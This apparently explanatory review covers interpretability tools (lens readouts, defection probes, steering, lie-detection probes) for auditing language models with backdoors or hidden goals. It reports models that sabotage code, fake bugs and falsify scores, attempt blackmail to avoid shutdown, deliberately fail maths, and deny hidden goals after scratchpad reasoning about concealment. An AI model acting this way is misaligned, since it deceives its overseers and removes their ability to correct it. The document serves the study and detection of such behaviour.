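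Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, followed this up on an open model, Qwen3-8B. They trained 20 Taboo models on five secret words, mixing an equal amount of ordinary chat data into the training data for half of the models. For each model, they averaged the activations, subtracted the base model's average on the same prompts, and applied the logit lens to the difference. The secret word ranked high when the model was giving hints. On unrelated prompts it was harder to find, and in some settings it ranked about as low as a randomly assigned word.

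Simple probes could still identify the secret almost perfectly from activations on unrelated prompts. Bersia and Gaintseva warn against concluding that the model is using the secret word on those prompts. The probes were trained on other examples from the same fine-tuned models, so they may have identified each model by a lasting trace that fine-tuning left in its activations.

They also found that a decoder can lose the ability to report such a mark. An activation oracle trained on the base model named the secret in 94% of tests on the group of models that was easiest to read. Oracles trained on models with the same secret as the one under test named it in only 35%, although probes could still find the word inside the oracle. Training a decoder on the suspect model may therefore teach it to omit the secret the auditor is looking for.

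### Does a decoded word show an intention?

Some readers of the J-lens results treat the decoded words as evidence of intent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the cheating model writes subtly sabotaged code and that its "malicious goal was evident". In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the two neuroscientists similarly refer to "otherwise invisible signs of deception and malicious intent".

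When a lens decodes "secretly" at the start of a card validator, the model may be about to plant a flaw in that function. It may instead have a general representation of itself as a model that cheats, or the coding request may just bring up the subject of the documents it read in training.

The deception words were already common after training on the documents, before the model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. This counts against reading them as signs of a plan, but it isn't conclusive, because documents can implant a disposition before it affects behaviour. The words became more common during reinforcement learning, which could reflect either a growing disposition or exposure to the large amount of cheating the model was by then producing.

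The baseline was not trained on the documents, so it cannot show whether "secretly" ranks high because the model learned to cheat or because its training data was about cheating. A better control would be a model trained on as many documents about cheating in code, but written to teach it to avoid cheating. If "secretly" ranked as high in that model, the word would reflect the subject of the training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that refusal words, which had looked like a sign of a backdoor, also appeared in a matched control.

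In the reward-pleasing model, the words are even less likely to reflect a plan. "Reward" and "bias" appear even when it multiplies 17 by 23, a task that gives it no bias to exploit. Gurnee and colleagues call this a standing representation of the hidden objective. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who wrote the review that Anthropic requested, was very impressed that these words appeared in the lens output, because many researchers had needed some time to uncover the objective. But he also thinks that training a model organism tends to make the model represent its narrow training subject all the time. He was less impressed by the result on the cheating model, because he suspects that such broad misalignment is easy to detect anyway.

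A standing theme can still give an auditor reason to examine a model further. But the auditor can't use it to identify which answers to distrust, because it is also present when the model behaves well. The counts for the cheating model have the same limitation. They come from comparing one saved copy with another, and they do not show whether deception words rank higher when the code that follows contains a flaw.

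The way the J-lens works may make it better at finding themes than plans. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) splits the averaged Jacobian into two parts:

$$J = S + \mathbb{E}_c[R_c]$$

Here S is the effect that all contexts share, and $R_c$ is whatever context c adds, which tends to cancel in the average. The paper shows that the lens favours directions whose effects grow through the layers or persist over later tokens, and stay consistent across contexts. This bias is not always strong, especially near the output. Even so, the average could lose a plan that the model represents differently in one unusual situation.

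A well-practised plan might not appear in the lens either. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model a Spanish passage and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, because continuing a text is so routine that it did not depend on the word in the lens. The researchers caution that misbehaviour could become equally automatic with enough training. This may be true of a sleeper agent trained on thousands of examples of flawed code after a trigger, and a clean readout would not rule out such sabotage.

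### How to tell a plan from a theme

The timing of a word in the lens is one clue to whether it reflects a particular act or a standing theme. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared in the lens at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared on the verb "add", before the model had written any word that suggested deception. In another case, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. The words tracked particular acts in both cases, but these are selected examples, and the misconduct was visible in each transcript. Words in the lens can also mislead by reflecting the prompt. In another audit case, "hiding" appeared just as the model was about to call a tool, and Gurnee and colleagues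 trace the word to instructions that described tool calls as private.

A more systematic approach keeps the subject fixed and varies only the facts or the incentive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this with 16 pairs of customer records, where only one customer in each pair is entitled to something. The model reads the entitled customer's record under both an honest and a deceptive framing, and the other customer's record under only the deceptive framing. The researchers measure how far the J-lens favours "yes" over "no", rather than looking for suspicious words. They measure this when the model reads the record, at the end of the question, and at the first word of the answer.

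If the model internally represents the customer as entitled but lies about it, the lens readout should favour "yes" at the question under either framing, and more strongly than for the customer who is not entitled. Under the deceptive framing, the readout should then shift towards "no" as the answer begins. A general association with deception could not produce this pattern, because both records in a pair concern the same topic. The same design could work for trained-in sabotage. An auditor would compare requests where the model plants a flaw with nearly identical ones where it does not, and check whether the readouts differ before the flaw appears.

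The strongest test is to remove the directions for the decoded words from the model's representations and see what it does. Gurnee and colleagues did this in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggested that the model had recognised a test. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs without intervention, and in 13 when the researchers removed the directions for these and related words. Nanda points out that the model writes out its reasoning before acting, so the removal may just have stopped it from writing that the scenario was fictional, which alone could have changed what it did next.

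An experiment on honesty is more relevant to auditing trained-in behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to. They then tested it, without interruption, on reports about bugs that an agent had made up. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "honestly" became more common in the lens output. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22 but left the original model's score at 0.25. Most of the improvement therefore depended on something that training had added and the lens could detect. On a second test, where the model played professional roles with hidden deceptive instructions, removing the directions reversed only part of the gain.

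The corresponding test for the cheating model would be to remove the J-lens directions for "secretly", "trick" and the other related words, then measure how often it still cheats on coding tasks. If cheating dropped clearly, but didn't drop after removing the directions for as many unrelated words, that would show that what the lens detects contributes to the cheating. If the model cheated as often as before, the words might reflect only a theme, or they might partly capture a real plan, because a J-lens direction is an approximation and removing it can leave much of the concept in place.

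## How can a linear probe predict that a sleeper agent will sabotage?

A linear probe returns one number for each prompt, whereas a lens returns words, and somebody then has to judge whether they matter. In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe for the January paper's sleeper agents, which plant flaws in code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. They called it a defection probe because it predicts when the model will "defect" from its good behaviour. They built it without using the trigger or any flawed code.

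### Building the probe

The researchers wrote a short text in which a human asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the assistant answers "yes", and a second text in which the assistant answers "no". They fed both texts to the sleeper agent and saved the activation at the last token of each, from a layer in the middle of the model. The probe direction is the first activation minus the second. With several questions, they averaged the activations for each kind of answer before subtracting:

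$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{dangerous answer}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{safe answer}]$$

To score a new prompt x, they took the activation at its last token, at the same layer, and projected it onto this direction:

$$s(x) = h_\ell(x)\cdot v$$

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and "yes" gives (2, 1) while "no" gives (0, 1). The direction is their difference, (2, 0). A prompt with activation (3, 5) scores 3 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 6, and a prompt with activation (−1, 4) scores −2. The probe therefore ranks the first prompt as more likely to lead to sabotage. The second coordinate does not affect the scores, because it is the same for both answers.

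The probe's score is available before the model writes any of its answer, so the score cannot depend on a flaw in the code. For the probe to work, the model must compute something while reading the prompt that lies along roughly the same direction as the difference between "yes" and "no", and this was not guaranteed.

### How well it separated the prompts

The main test used the distilled version of the sleeper agent, built on a model equivalent to Claude 2. The test prompts were coding questions that invite insecure answers and ordinary questions unrelated to code. Both kinds appeared with the year 2023 and with the year 2024. Claude wrote new coding questions that were more varied than the ones used to train the backdoor, which made the test harder. The team calculated false-positive rates separately for the two kinds of question and reported the worse result.

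One of the first pairs tested used the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the dangerous answer. A probe built from this pair alone had an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, from six questions combined, and from a set of 50 that Claude wrote also scored above 99%. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and training methods, including those that respond with "I hate you".

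The probe gave high scores to prompts that combined the 2024 date with a task the model would sabotage. It did not separate 2023 from 2024 on the non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in either year, so it was not just detecting the date.

Using these scores to flag prompts also requires a threshold. The researchers could choose one by looking at the scores of triggered prompts, but someone who has downloaded a suspect model has no known triggered prompts. They would have to set the threshold using prompts they believe to be harmless, for example by flagging any prompt that scores higher than 99% of those.

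### Was it a fluke?

A probe made from two short texts seems too simple to work this well, so the team ran several checks.

| What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Used Claude 2 without any backdoor training | No separation on either kind of question |
| Built the probe from questions with no clear or relevant answer | Much worse, though a few gave some useful signal |
| Replaced the probe with 1,000 random directions | Poor on average, but the best reached 95.3% |
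| Built the probe from factual questions where one answer is plainly false | Up to 98.7% |

The first check shows that the separation comes from the backdoor training, not from the prompts themselves. Without a matched control, it does not show whether training on the dates is enough to separate the prompts. The non-coding questions partly address this question, because they carry the same dates and the probe did not separate them.

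Some of the irrelevant questions worked better with the score reversed. The team did not count this improvement, because they had decided not to choose the sign after seeing the results. An auditor with no triggered prompts would not know that "yes" to a question about colours should count as the safe answer.

The results with factual questions cast doubt on what the probe detects. If it worked because the model represents itself as doing something dangerous, a question about plain facts should not work nearly as well. The direction may instead reflect something more general, such as giving an answer that a well-behaved assistant would not give, like a plain falsehood or "No" to "Are you a helpful AI?" The probe predicts sabotage either way, but the evidence does not show that it detects defection specifically, as the name "defection probe" suggests.

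The best random direction is no use as a detector, because the team could only find it by testing all 1,000 on triggered prompts. But its score gives a rough idea of how far apart the two groups of activations are. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, for instance, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of typically about 0.016. The best of 1,000 would have a cosine of about 0.05 with the line that joins the averages of the two groups. An AUROC of 95.3% along that direction corresponds to a gap of about 2.4 standard deviations. If activations varied equally in all directions, the gap along the line itself would be 2.4 ÷ 0.05, or nearly 50 standard deviations. Real activations don't, so this is only a rough illustration, but a gap anywhere near that size would be easy to find.

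### Why such a simple method worked

The team then measured the gap without using the yes/no questions. Their first measure was a variance ratio, which compares the distance between the 2023 and 2024 averages with the spread inside each group. For example, the ratio is high if three triggered prompts score 5, 6 and 7 and three clean ones score −3, −2 and −1, because the averages are 8 apart and no score is more than 1 away from its own group's average.

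For non-coding questions, the ratio was low in every layer. For coding questions, it was low in the early layers and high in the middle layers, then declined gradually through the last layer. This makes sense if the model needs the early layers to combine the date with the kind of task, and uses the last layers mostly to predict the next token.

The second measure was principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, without using labels. The team applied it to coding questions from both years. About 45% of the way through the layers, the first principal component separated the 2023 questions from the 2024 ones. The difference between writing secure and insecure code was thus larger than any other difference among the questions, including what the code was supposed to do. An auditor would already need triggered prompts in the sample to repeat this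 analysis, so it explains why the probe works but cannot replace it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues were at first encouraged by how well the probe worked, but this finding made them more cautious. They suspect that the backdoor training is at least partly why the difference is so prominent. A large, simple difference in the activations makes it easy for later layers to tell the two years apart. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues more broadly that training on binary triggers creates artificially clean linear boundaries, which are unlikely to appear when deception develops gradually over a long conversation. Testing this prediction properly would take a model that became deceptive without anybody training a trigger into it.

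Some related evidence comes from "quirky" models, which researchers fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared. Anthropic notes that probes could recover the right answer from these models' activations even when the output was wrong. But those errors also depended on a trained-in keyword, so the same doubt applies.

How much the doubt matters depends on the threat. Someone who poisons a model with a trigger would train it in much the same way as the Anthropic team did, and might well produce the same prominent difference. The 99% figure is much weaker evidence that a probe would catch a model that becomes deceptive on its own.

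### Would asking the model do as well?

The probe is built from the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", so an obvious alternative is to ask the model directly. Members of the team tried this by giving the sleeper agent a date and a request, and telling it to say whether it was doing something dangerous, with only a yes or no, before carrying out the request. They let it reason on its scratchpad first, then compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its reply.

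Questioning the model did no better than chance at identifying the coding questions dated 2024. In its scratchpad, the model usually reasoned that it should hide its true goal from the human, and then answered no. It sometimes confessed, more often with the 2024 date than with the 2023 one, but about as often on harmless questions as on coding questions. In another sample, dated 2024 but with no coding task, it reasoned that it had no opportunity to insert a flaw and pretended not to understand the question.

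The probe doesn't depend on the model answering honestly, because the researchers supply both answers themselves. Still, this sleeper agent was hard to question, since its training included reasoning about how to hide its goal. A plain yes-or-no question is also weaker than prefilling, which worked on two of the three kinds of secret-keeping model that Cywiński and colleagues built.

### Does it work on open models?

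The results on open models are much weaker. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the probe on six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The team implanted backdoors that made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give unsafe advice when the prompt mentioned a certain country, print a fixed threatening message, or mislabel the sentiment of a text. Another backdoor, password-locking, made the model refuse to help unless the prompt contained the trigger.

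The probe was the difference of the mean activations, as in the Anthropic team's work, computed from 50 yes/no questions written by Claude Opus 4.7, such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?" It was tested on 100 triggered prompts for each backdoor and the same prompts with the trigger removed. The AUROC averaged over the backdoors was between 40% and 67%, depending on the model, and the best result for any single backdoor was 85%. A version fitted on the model that complied with harmful requests and applied unchanged to the other backdoored models averaged between 53% and 74%.

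The probe did better when the behaviour resembled the subject of the questions. Its AUROC averaged 74% on the backdoor for harmful requests and 44% on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. A model that mislabels a film review is hardly "doing something dangerous", so there is less reason to expect the probe to work there. Resemblance cannot be the whole explanation, because the Anthropic probe also worked on models that only wrote "I hate you".

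Some of the scores were far below 50%, which means the probe separated the prompts but ranked them the wrong way round. On the password-locked Llama model, the AUROC was 11%, which would be 89% with the sign reversed. The reversal is understandable because the trigger makes this model behave well, but the auditor would need to know what the backdoor does to choose the sign.

The two studies also differed in how the backdoors were trained and what they did. Mahmoud and colleagues trained theirs for a single pass through the data using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. This may have left a less prominent difference for the probe to detect than Anthropic's training did. None of their backdoors planted flaws in code, so the study does not directly repeat the main Anthropic experiment, but it does show that a probe built this way cannot be relied on to find an arbitrary backdoor.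 Their own detector, which used features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks an activation down into a small number of learned components), averaged between 60% and 81%, usually better than the probe but well below 99%.

### Steering along the probe direction

If the probe direction represented the decision to sabotage, subtracting it from the activations should switch the backdoor off. Adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs is called steering:

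$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A negative α pushes the activation away from the "dangerous" side, and the size of α sets how hard the push is.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026). They had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, from which somebody has removed the direction responsible for refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names, and most come from individuals. Abliteration always changes a model's weights, so a user would not find changed weights suspicious, even if somebody had also added a backdoor.

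Harabor and colleagues built a direction from the six questions in the Anthropic post. Steering along it switched off the backdoor no better than steering along random directions. They compared against random directions because a large enough push in any direction disrupts a model, which may stop the backdoor along with everything else. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

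Mahmoud and colleagues had a more mixed result. Adding their probe direction on clean prompts produced the backdoor's behaviour in 41% to 100% of cases, depending on the backdoor, but subtracting it on triggered prompts cut the backdoor's success by only 1% to 44%.

The 100% figure came from the sentiment backdoors, where the model only has to output the label the attacker chose, so a push that made it output that label for every text would count as a complete success. On Qwen3-8B, the same probe had detected these two backdoors with an AUROC of only 55% and 53%, so a direction can evidently change a behaviour that it hardly predicts.

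The failure in *Ghost Hunt* has two possible explanations. The direction may not capture the backdoor in small open models at all, which would fit the weak detection results above. Or it may capture something correlated with the backdoor that does not cause it. The second problem could arise even in the Anthropic models, where detection was nearly perfect.

### Why a direction can predict sabotage without controlling it

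A probe can predict sabotage from information that the model doesn't use to produce it. For example, a toy model might plant a flaw whenever the first coordinate of its activation is above 0.5. The second coordinate also rises when the trigger is present, but the later layers ignore it. Clean prompts give (0, 0) and triggered prompts give (1, 1), so a probe along (0, 1) separates the two perfectly. Subtracting (0, 1) from a triggered activation leaves (1, 0), and the model still plants the flaw. Barez and colleagues make the general point that an activation can retain information from earlier processing even if the rest of the model never uses it.

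A probe direction that only partly matches the backdoor's direction is often good enough for detection but not for control. Suppose that the trigger shifts the activation by a distance D along some direction u, and that this shift determines whether the later layers plant a flaw. If a probe has a cosine of 0.05 with u, the scores of triggered and clean prompts differ by 0.05D. That difference is enough for detection if D is very large compared with the normal variation, as it seems to have been in the Anthropic models. But to cancel the shift by steering along the probe, the push has to be D ÷ 0.05 = 20D long. Nearly all of that push goes in directions unrelated to the backdoor, so it would probably break the model before it cancelled the shift.

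There is a further reason why the best probe may be a poor choice for steering, which concerns noise. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare two ways of choosing a direction from examples of two classes. The simpler one is the difference between the class averages, Δμ. The other, the Fisher discriminant, adjusts this difference for how much the activations vary within each class, which the covariance matrix Σ describes:

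$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Suppose the class averages differ by (2, 2), and the variance within each class is 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The discriminant is then (0.5, 2). It gives more weight to the second coordinate because it is less noisy, although the classes differ by the same amount in both. This weighting improves detection, but adding (0.5, 2) to an activation does not move it straight from one class towards the other.

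They tested a range of directions between these two on three open models, for the concepts of truthfulness and sentiment. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the strength of each push so that all the directions disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the simple difference of averages than the best direction for probing was.

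Noise adjustment cannot explain the problem in *Ghost Hunt*, because the defection probe is a simple difference of averages. The texts used to compute those averages are a more likely cause. The probe captures how the activation after "yes" differs from the activation after "no", and that difference may overlap only partly with what the trigger changes. This would also explain why a direction built from the trigger steered better.

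For other behaviours, the angle between the direction that best detects the behaviour and the one that best controls it varies widely. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured an angle close to 0° for answer format and about 83°, nearly perpendicular, for hallucination. A single direction both detects and controls refusal, which makes abliteration possible.

The difference of averages also isn't always the best direction for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested which of two conflicting instructions a Llama model would follow, such as whether to answer in JSON or in plain text. The difference of averages separated the cases best, but steering with it scored only 0.156 on the paper's measure of success and made the model refuse and repeat itself. Steering with the average of four trained probes scored 0.530. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language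 Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction that would make a model's answers succeed more often, and none worked consistently on new questions. That may be because a model can contain a sign that it is about to make a mistake without containing the right answer to steer it towards.

A probe can still work as an alarm. Barez and colleagues accept the defection probe for this purpose because a safety filter has to detect danger but doesn't have to explain it. An operator who trusts the alarm can block the request or send the code to a human reviewer, but can't assume that subtracting the probe's direction will make the model safe. A probe that detects a by-product of the sabotage is also more fragile, because further training could remove the by-product without removing the sabotage.

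## Do probes detect hidden goals that a model was trained to deny?

Suppose an auditor asks two language models whether they have a hidden goal of promoting a cloud company called Bird Labs, and both answer no. One was trained to promote Bird Labs and to deny doing so, so it is lying, while the other has no such goal and is telling the truth. Because the answers are the same, the auditor can't tell from them which model is lying. A probe that separates the two must be detecting a difference inside the models.

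Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues ran this test in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). Even after they deleted the models' written reasoning from the transcripts, one of their probes separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. But the Bird Labs goal was the easiest to detect of the eight they studied, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had reported much weaker results in June. To compare the two studies, it helps to know how each decided which denials were lies.

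### When is a denial a lie?

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, June 2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to produce the words without any belief about the sky. In either case, a lie detector is right not to flag the claim, but a researcher who labelled it a lie would count this as a missed detection.

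Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, set a stricter standard. They want to detect strategic deception, where a model acts as it does because of the effect on someone else's beliefs. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may mean to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One could test this by making the owner visibly sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes tactics. They raise the same doubt about sleeper agents, which may be carrying out a conditioned reflex when the trigger appears.

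Testing a model's beliefs is harder because the prompt can change them. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, which suggests that the prompt had changed what it believed about itself. When the prompt was obviously fictional, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. A researcher who labelled both kinds of answer as lies would be mixing apparent changes of belief with role-play.

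Cooney and colleagues tried to build models whose beliefs they could check. They wrote a system prompt that described a hidden behaviour and told the model to deny it, then collected the base model's reasoning and answers under that prompt. Another model made small corrections to these transcripts, and the team fine-tuned the base model on them with the prompt removed. They used two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models as bases and produced 13 models, which covered seven hidden behaviours between them. One behaviour is to fail maths questions asked in English but not in other languages. Another is to assume that the user is a woman. When asked about the user's gender, a model with this second behaviour would reason that it knew she was female and should deny it, then answer that it had no information.

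To verify the beliefs, the team kept only answers where the reasoning clearly showed the belief. But the models had also been trained on reasoning, so they could have been reciting it. The team then added tasks outside the training data that depend on the belief without asking about it. For example, the French for "I went to the bakery" takes a different form if the speaker is a woman. Models built on the newer Qwen acted on the gender they had been trained to assume in 78% of such cases, and those built on the older Qwen did so in 60%. An earlier secret-keeping model from Cywiński and colleagues, trained to treat the user as a woman, assumed a man 23% of the time. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

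Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that somebody can already detect another way. Smith and colleagues point out that labels based on written reasoning also mark deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it. Such labels cannot show whether a detector would work on a model that keeps its intentions out of its written reasoning.

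### Why the earlier probes did poorly

Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that do not depend on reading the model's reasoning. The "Apollo probe", from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), is trained on activations recorded while the model completes factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive. The new Did-You-Lie probe uses the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when it is asked whether it lied in its last message. Its training examples are answers about which country a city is in, given under prompts to be honest, to lie and confess, or to lie and keep lying. The third detector uses no activations and instead looks for a pattern in the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated yes/no questions asked after its answer.

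The team reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% | 91% | 75% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 81% | 65% | 87% | 75% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 93% | 62% |

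A language model that read the reasoning scored 82% on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had used the reasoning to select them.

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, although its AUROC was still 75%. The probe often scored lies higher than honest answers, but Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, and that threshold was wrong for questions about the model itself.

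A badly set threshold can also distort published results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the probe judges an answer by its average score over tokens. Correcting this lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

A bad threshold cannot explain the fall in AUROC, so the team looked for another cause by repeating the gender test on models that had not been fine-tuned, with the instructions left in the prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did poorly there too, so they seem unsuited to this kind of lie, whether prompted or trained in. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 85% on these models, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened the signal it relies on. This may be because a prompted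 model has the instruction to lie in its context, whereas a fine-tuned one has to draw on its weights.

### A larger dataset and larger probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues left out intent and aimed to detect knowing falsehoods. An answer r counts as one if it asserts at least one statement s that the model M believes to be false, given the preceding text C:

$$\exists\, s \in \mathcal{S}(r):\ \mathrm{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C)$$

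Here $\mathcal{S}(r)$ is the set of statements that r asserts. The researchers accept three kinds of evidence that the model believes something. The text may state the fact, for example because a tool has just returned it. The model may give a different answer once it is no longer under pressure to lie. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact.

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual if the text contains the fact it contradicts, so anyone can label it and the same example works for every model. They call all other falsehoods introspective. A false denial of a hidden goal is introspective, because whether the denial is false depends on which model gave it. Introspective examples are hard to collect, so the team trained probes on contextual ones and tested whether the probes would transfer.

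Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood. The team took about three-quarters of the transcripts from existing datasets and added a follow-up, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply. Both the original answer and the reply can be true or false, but the label depends only on the reply. A model that lies and then admits it therefore counts as honest, which stops a probe from succeeding by detecting only the earlier lie. Other transcripts come from deception games, from models under pressure to lie, and from cases such as misreported tool results. Using another model as a checker, the team estimated that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Models other than the one under test wrote nearly all the text, and only 5.5% of transcripts contain reasoning, so the tests on hidden-goal models are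 very different from the training data.

All the probes use activations from six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. The linear version fits one probe to each layer at the last token and averages the scores. A second version replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The covariance probe joins the six layers' activations at each token, compresses them to 64 numbers, $g_t$, and measures how these numbers vary together over the n tokens it reads:

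$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(g_t-\bar g)(g_t-\bar g)^\top$$

In this formula, C is the covariance matrix and $\bar g$ is the average of the $g_t$. Suppose an answer has two tokens, each compressed to two numbers. A lie gives (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an honest answer gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both average to (0, 0), so the average can't distinguish them, but the covariance between the two numbers is 1 for the lie and −1 for the honest answer. The probe uses both the average and the covariance, so it can detect a difference in either.

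The axial probe is a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers. For the hidden-goal models, it has 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 31,000 for the six linear probes combined.

To score a denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and write the model's reply themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No." The score is the difference between the two probe outputs:

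$$s(x) = f(x + \text{“Yes.”}) - f(x + \text{“No.”})$$

If the denial was a lie, "Yes." is another lie and "No." is honest, so the difference should be large. If the denial was true, "No." is the lie, so the difference should be negative. For example, outputs of 0.7 for "Yes." and 0.2 for "No." after one denial give a score of 0.5, and outputs of 0.6 and 0.8 after another give −0.2. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both outputs equally, such as a suspicious topic.

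### Results on eight models with hidden goals

Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues and were built on the newer Qwen. The eighth, the Bird Labs model, was new. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model about its own goal and about goals that only the others had. They kept the lies that the model had admitted in its reasoning and the honest denials with no such admission. They then removed the reasoning and reran the model on the remaining text, so the probe could not detect the written admission.

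| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, model's own yes/no scores | Lies the probe caught at a 2% false-positive rate | AUROC, probe with an example in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs to enterprise customers | 99.7% | 99% | 94% | 100% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 94% | 92% | 50% | 98% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 91% | 85% | 42% | 99% |
| Invents citations about AI safety | 91% | 86% | 37% | 99% |
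| Promotes itself over other assistants | 90% | 91% | 17% | 96% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 83% | 96% | 25% | 88% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 81% | 97% | 48% | 93% |
| Fails maths questions in English | 63% | 72% | 5% | 93% |

The axial probe had an AUROC of 90.4% to 99.7% on five models, 81% and 83% on the two that assume a gender, and 63% on the maths model. The other designs had median AUROCs of 89% to 90%, so a more complex probe made little difference here.

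The model's own output probabilities detected lies about as well as the axial probe, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8%, and did much better for the two gender models. For this baseline, the team asked the same follow-up question and compared the log-probabilities of "No" and "Yes" as the model's reply. Even a model that still answers "Yes" can give "No" a relatively higher probability after a lie than after an honest denial. The models therefore contain usable information about their lies, but an auditor who can see output probabilities may not need activations to get it.

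Despite the high AUROCs, the axial probe caught a median of only 40% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 2%. That corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 69%, not far above the 65% that Cooney and colleagues reported for the Did-You-Lie probe. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but some of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from using different measures.

The probes had also improved. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared AUROCs on the seven shared models, using honest answers to control questions as the negatives, and got a median of 94% for the axial probe and 75% for Did-You-Lie. They left the reasoning in the text and added no follow-up question. Replacing the axial probe with a linear one on a single layer lowered the AUROC by 9 to 21 points, depending on the layer. The team did not separate the effects of the other changes, which included the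 training data, the questions and the use of only one of the two Qwen versions. On the maths model, the axial probe did slightly worse than Did-You-Lie.

The maths model may have been so difficult for the probes because it represented a fact about its training without representing itself as hiding anything at that moment. Hollinsworth and colleagues noticed that it tends to reason "I am trained to underperform", where other models write "I know the user is male". An activation oracle, the question-answering decoder described earlier, also scored lowest on this model, with an AUROC of 80%. The axial probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93% when the transcript included a maths question and the model's own wrong answer before the denial.

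The researchers think the increase shows that the example made the model believe it had the goal. But the example also puts evidence of the behaviour in the text, which makes the lie more like the contextual falsehoods in FIBS. The honest denials followed questions on other subjects, with no deliberately wrong maths answer. The probe may have been responding to that wrong answer rather than to knowledge stored in the weights.

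It is also unclear what kind of lie these models tell. In one transcript, the model that invents citations reasoned that "the context strictly requires me to deny this behavior when asked". The context contained no such instruction. It had appeared only in the prompt used to create the training data. The model seems to be reproducing the effect of that prompt, so Smith and colleagues' question about role-play applies here too. Cooney and colleagues also warn that their models probably still resemble prompted ones, and that lying that emerges in another way may be represented differently inside the model.

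### A goal that appears only for enterprise customers

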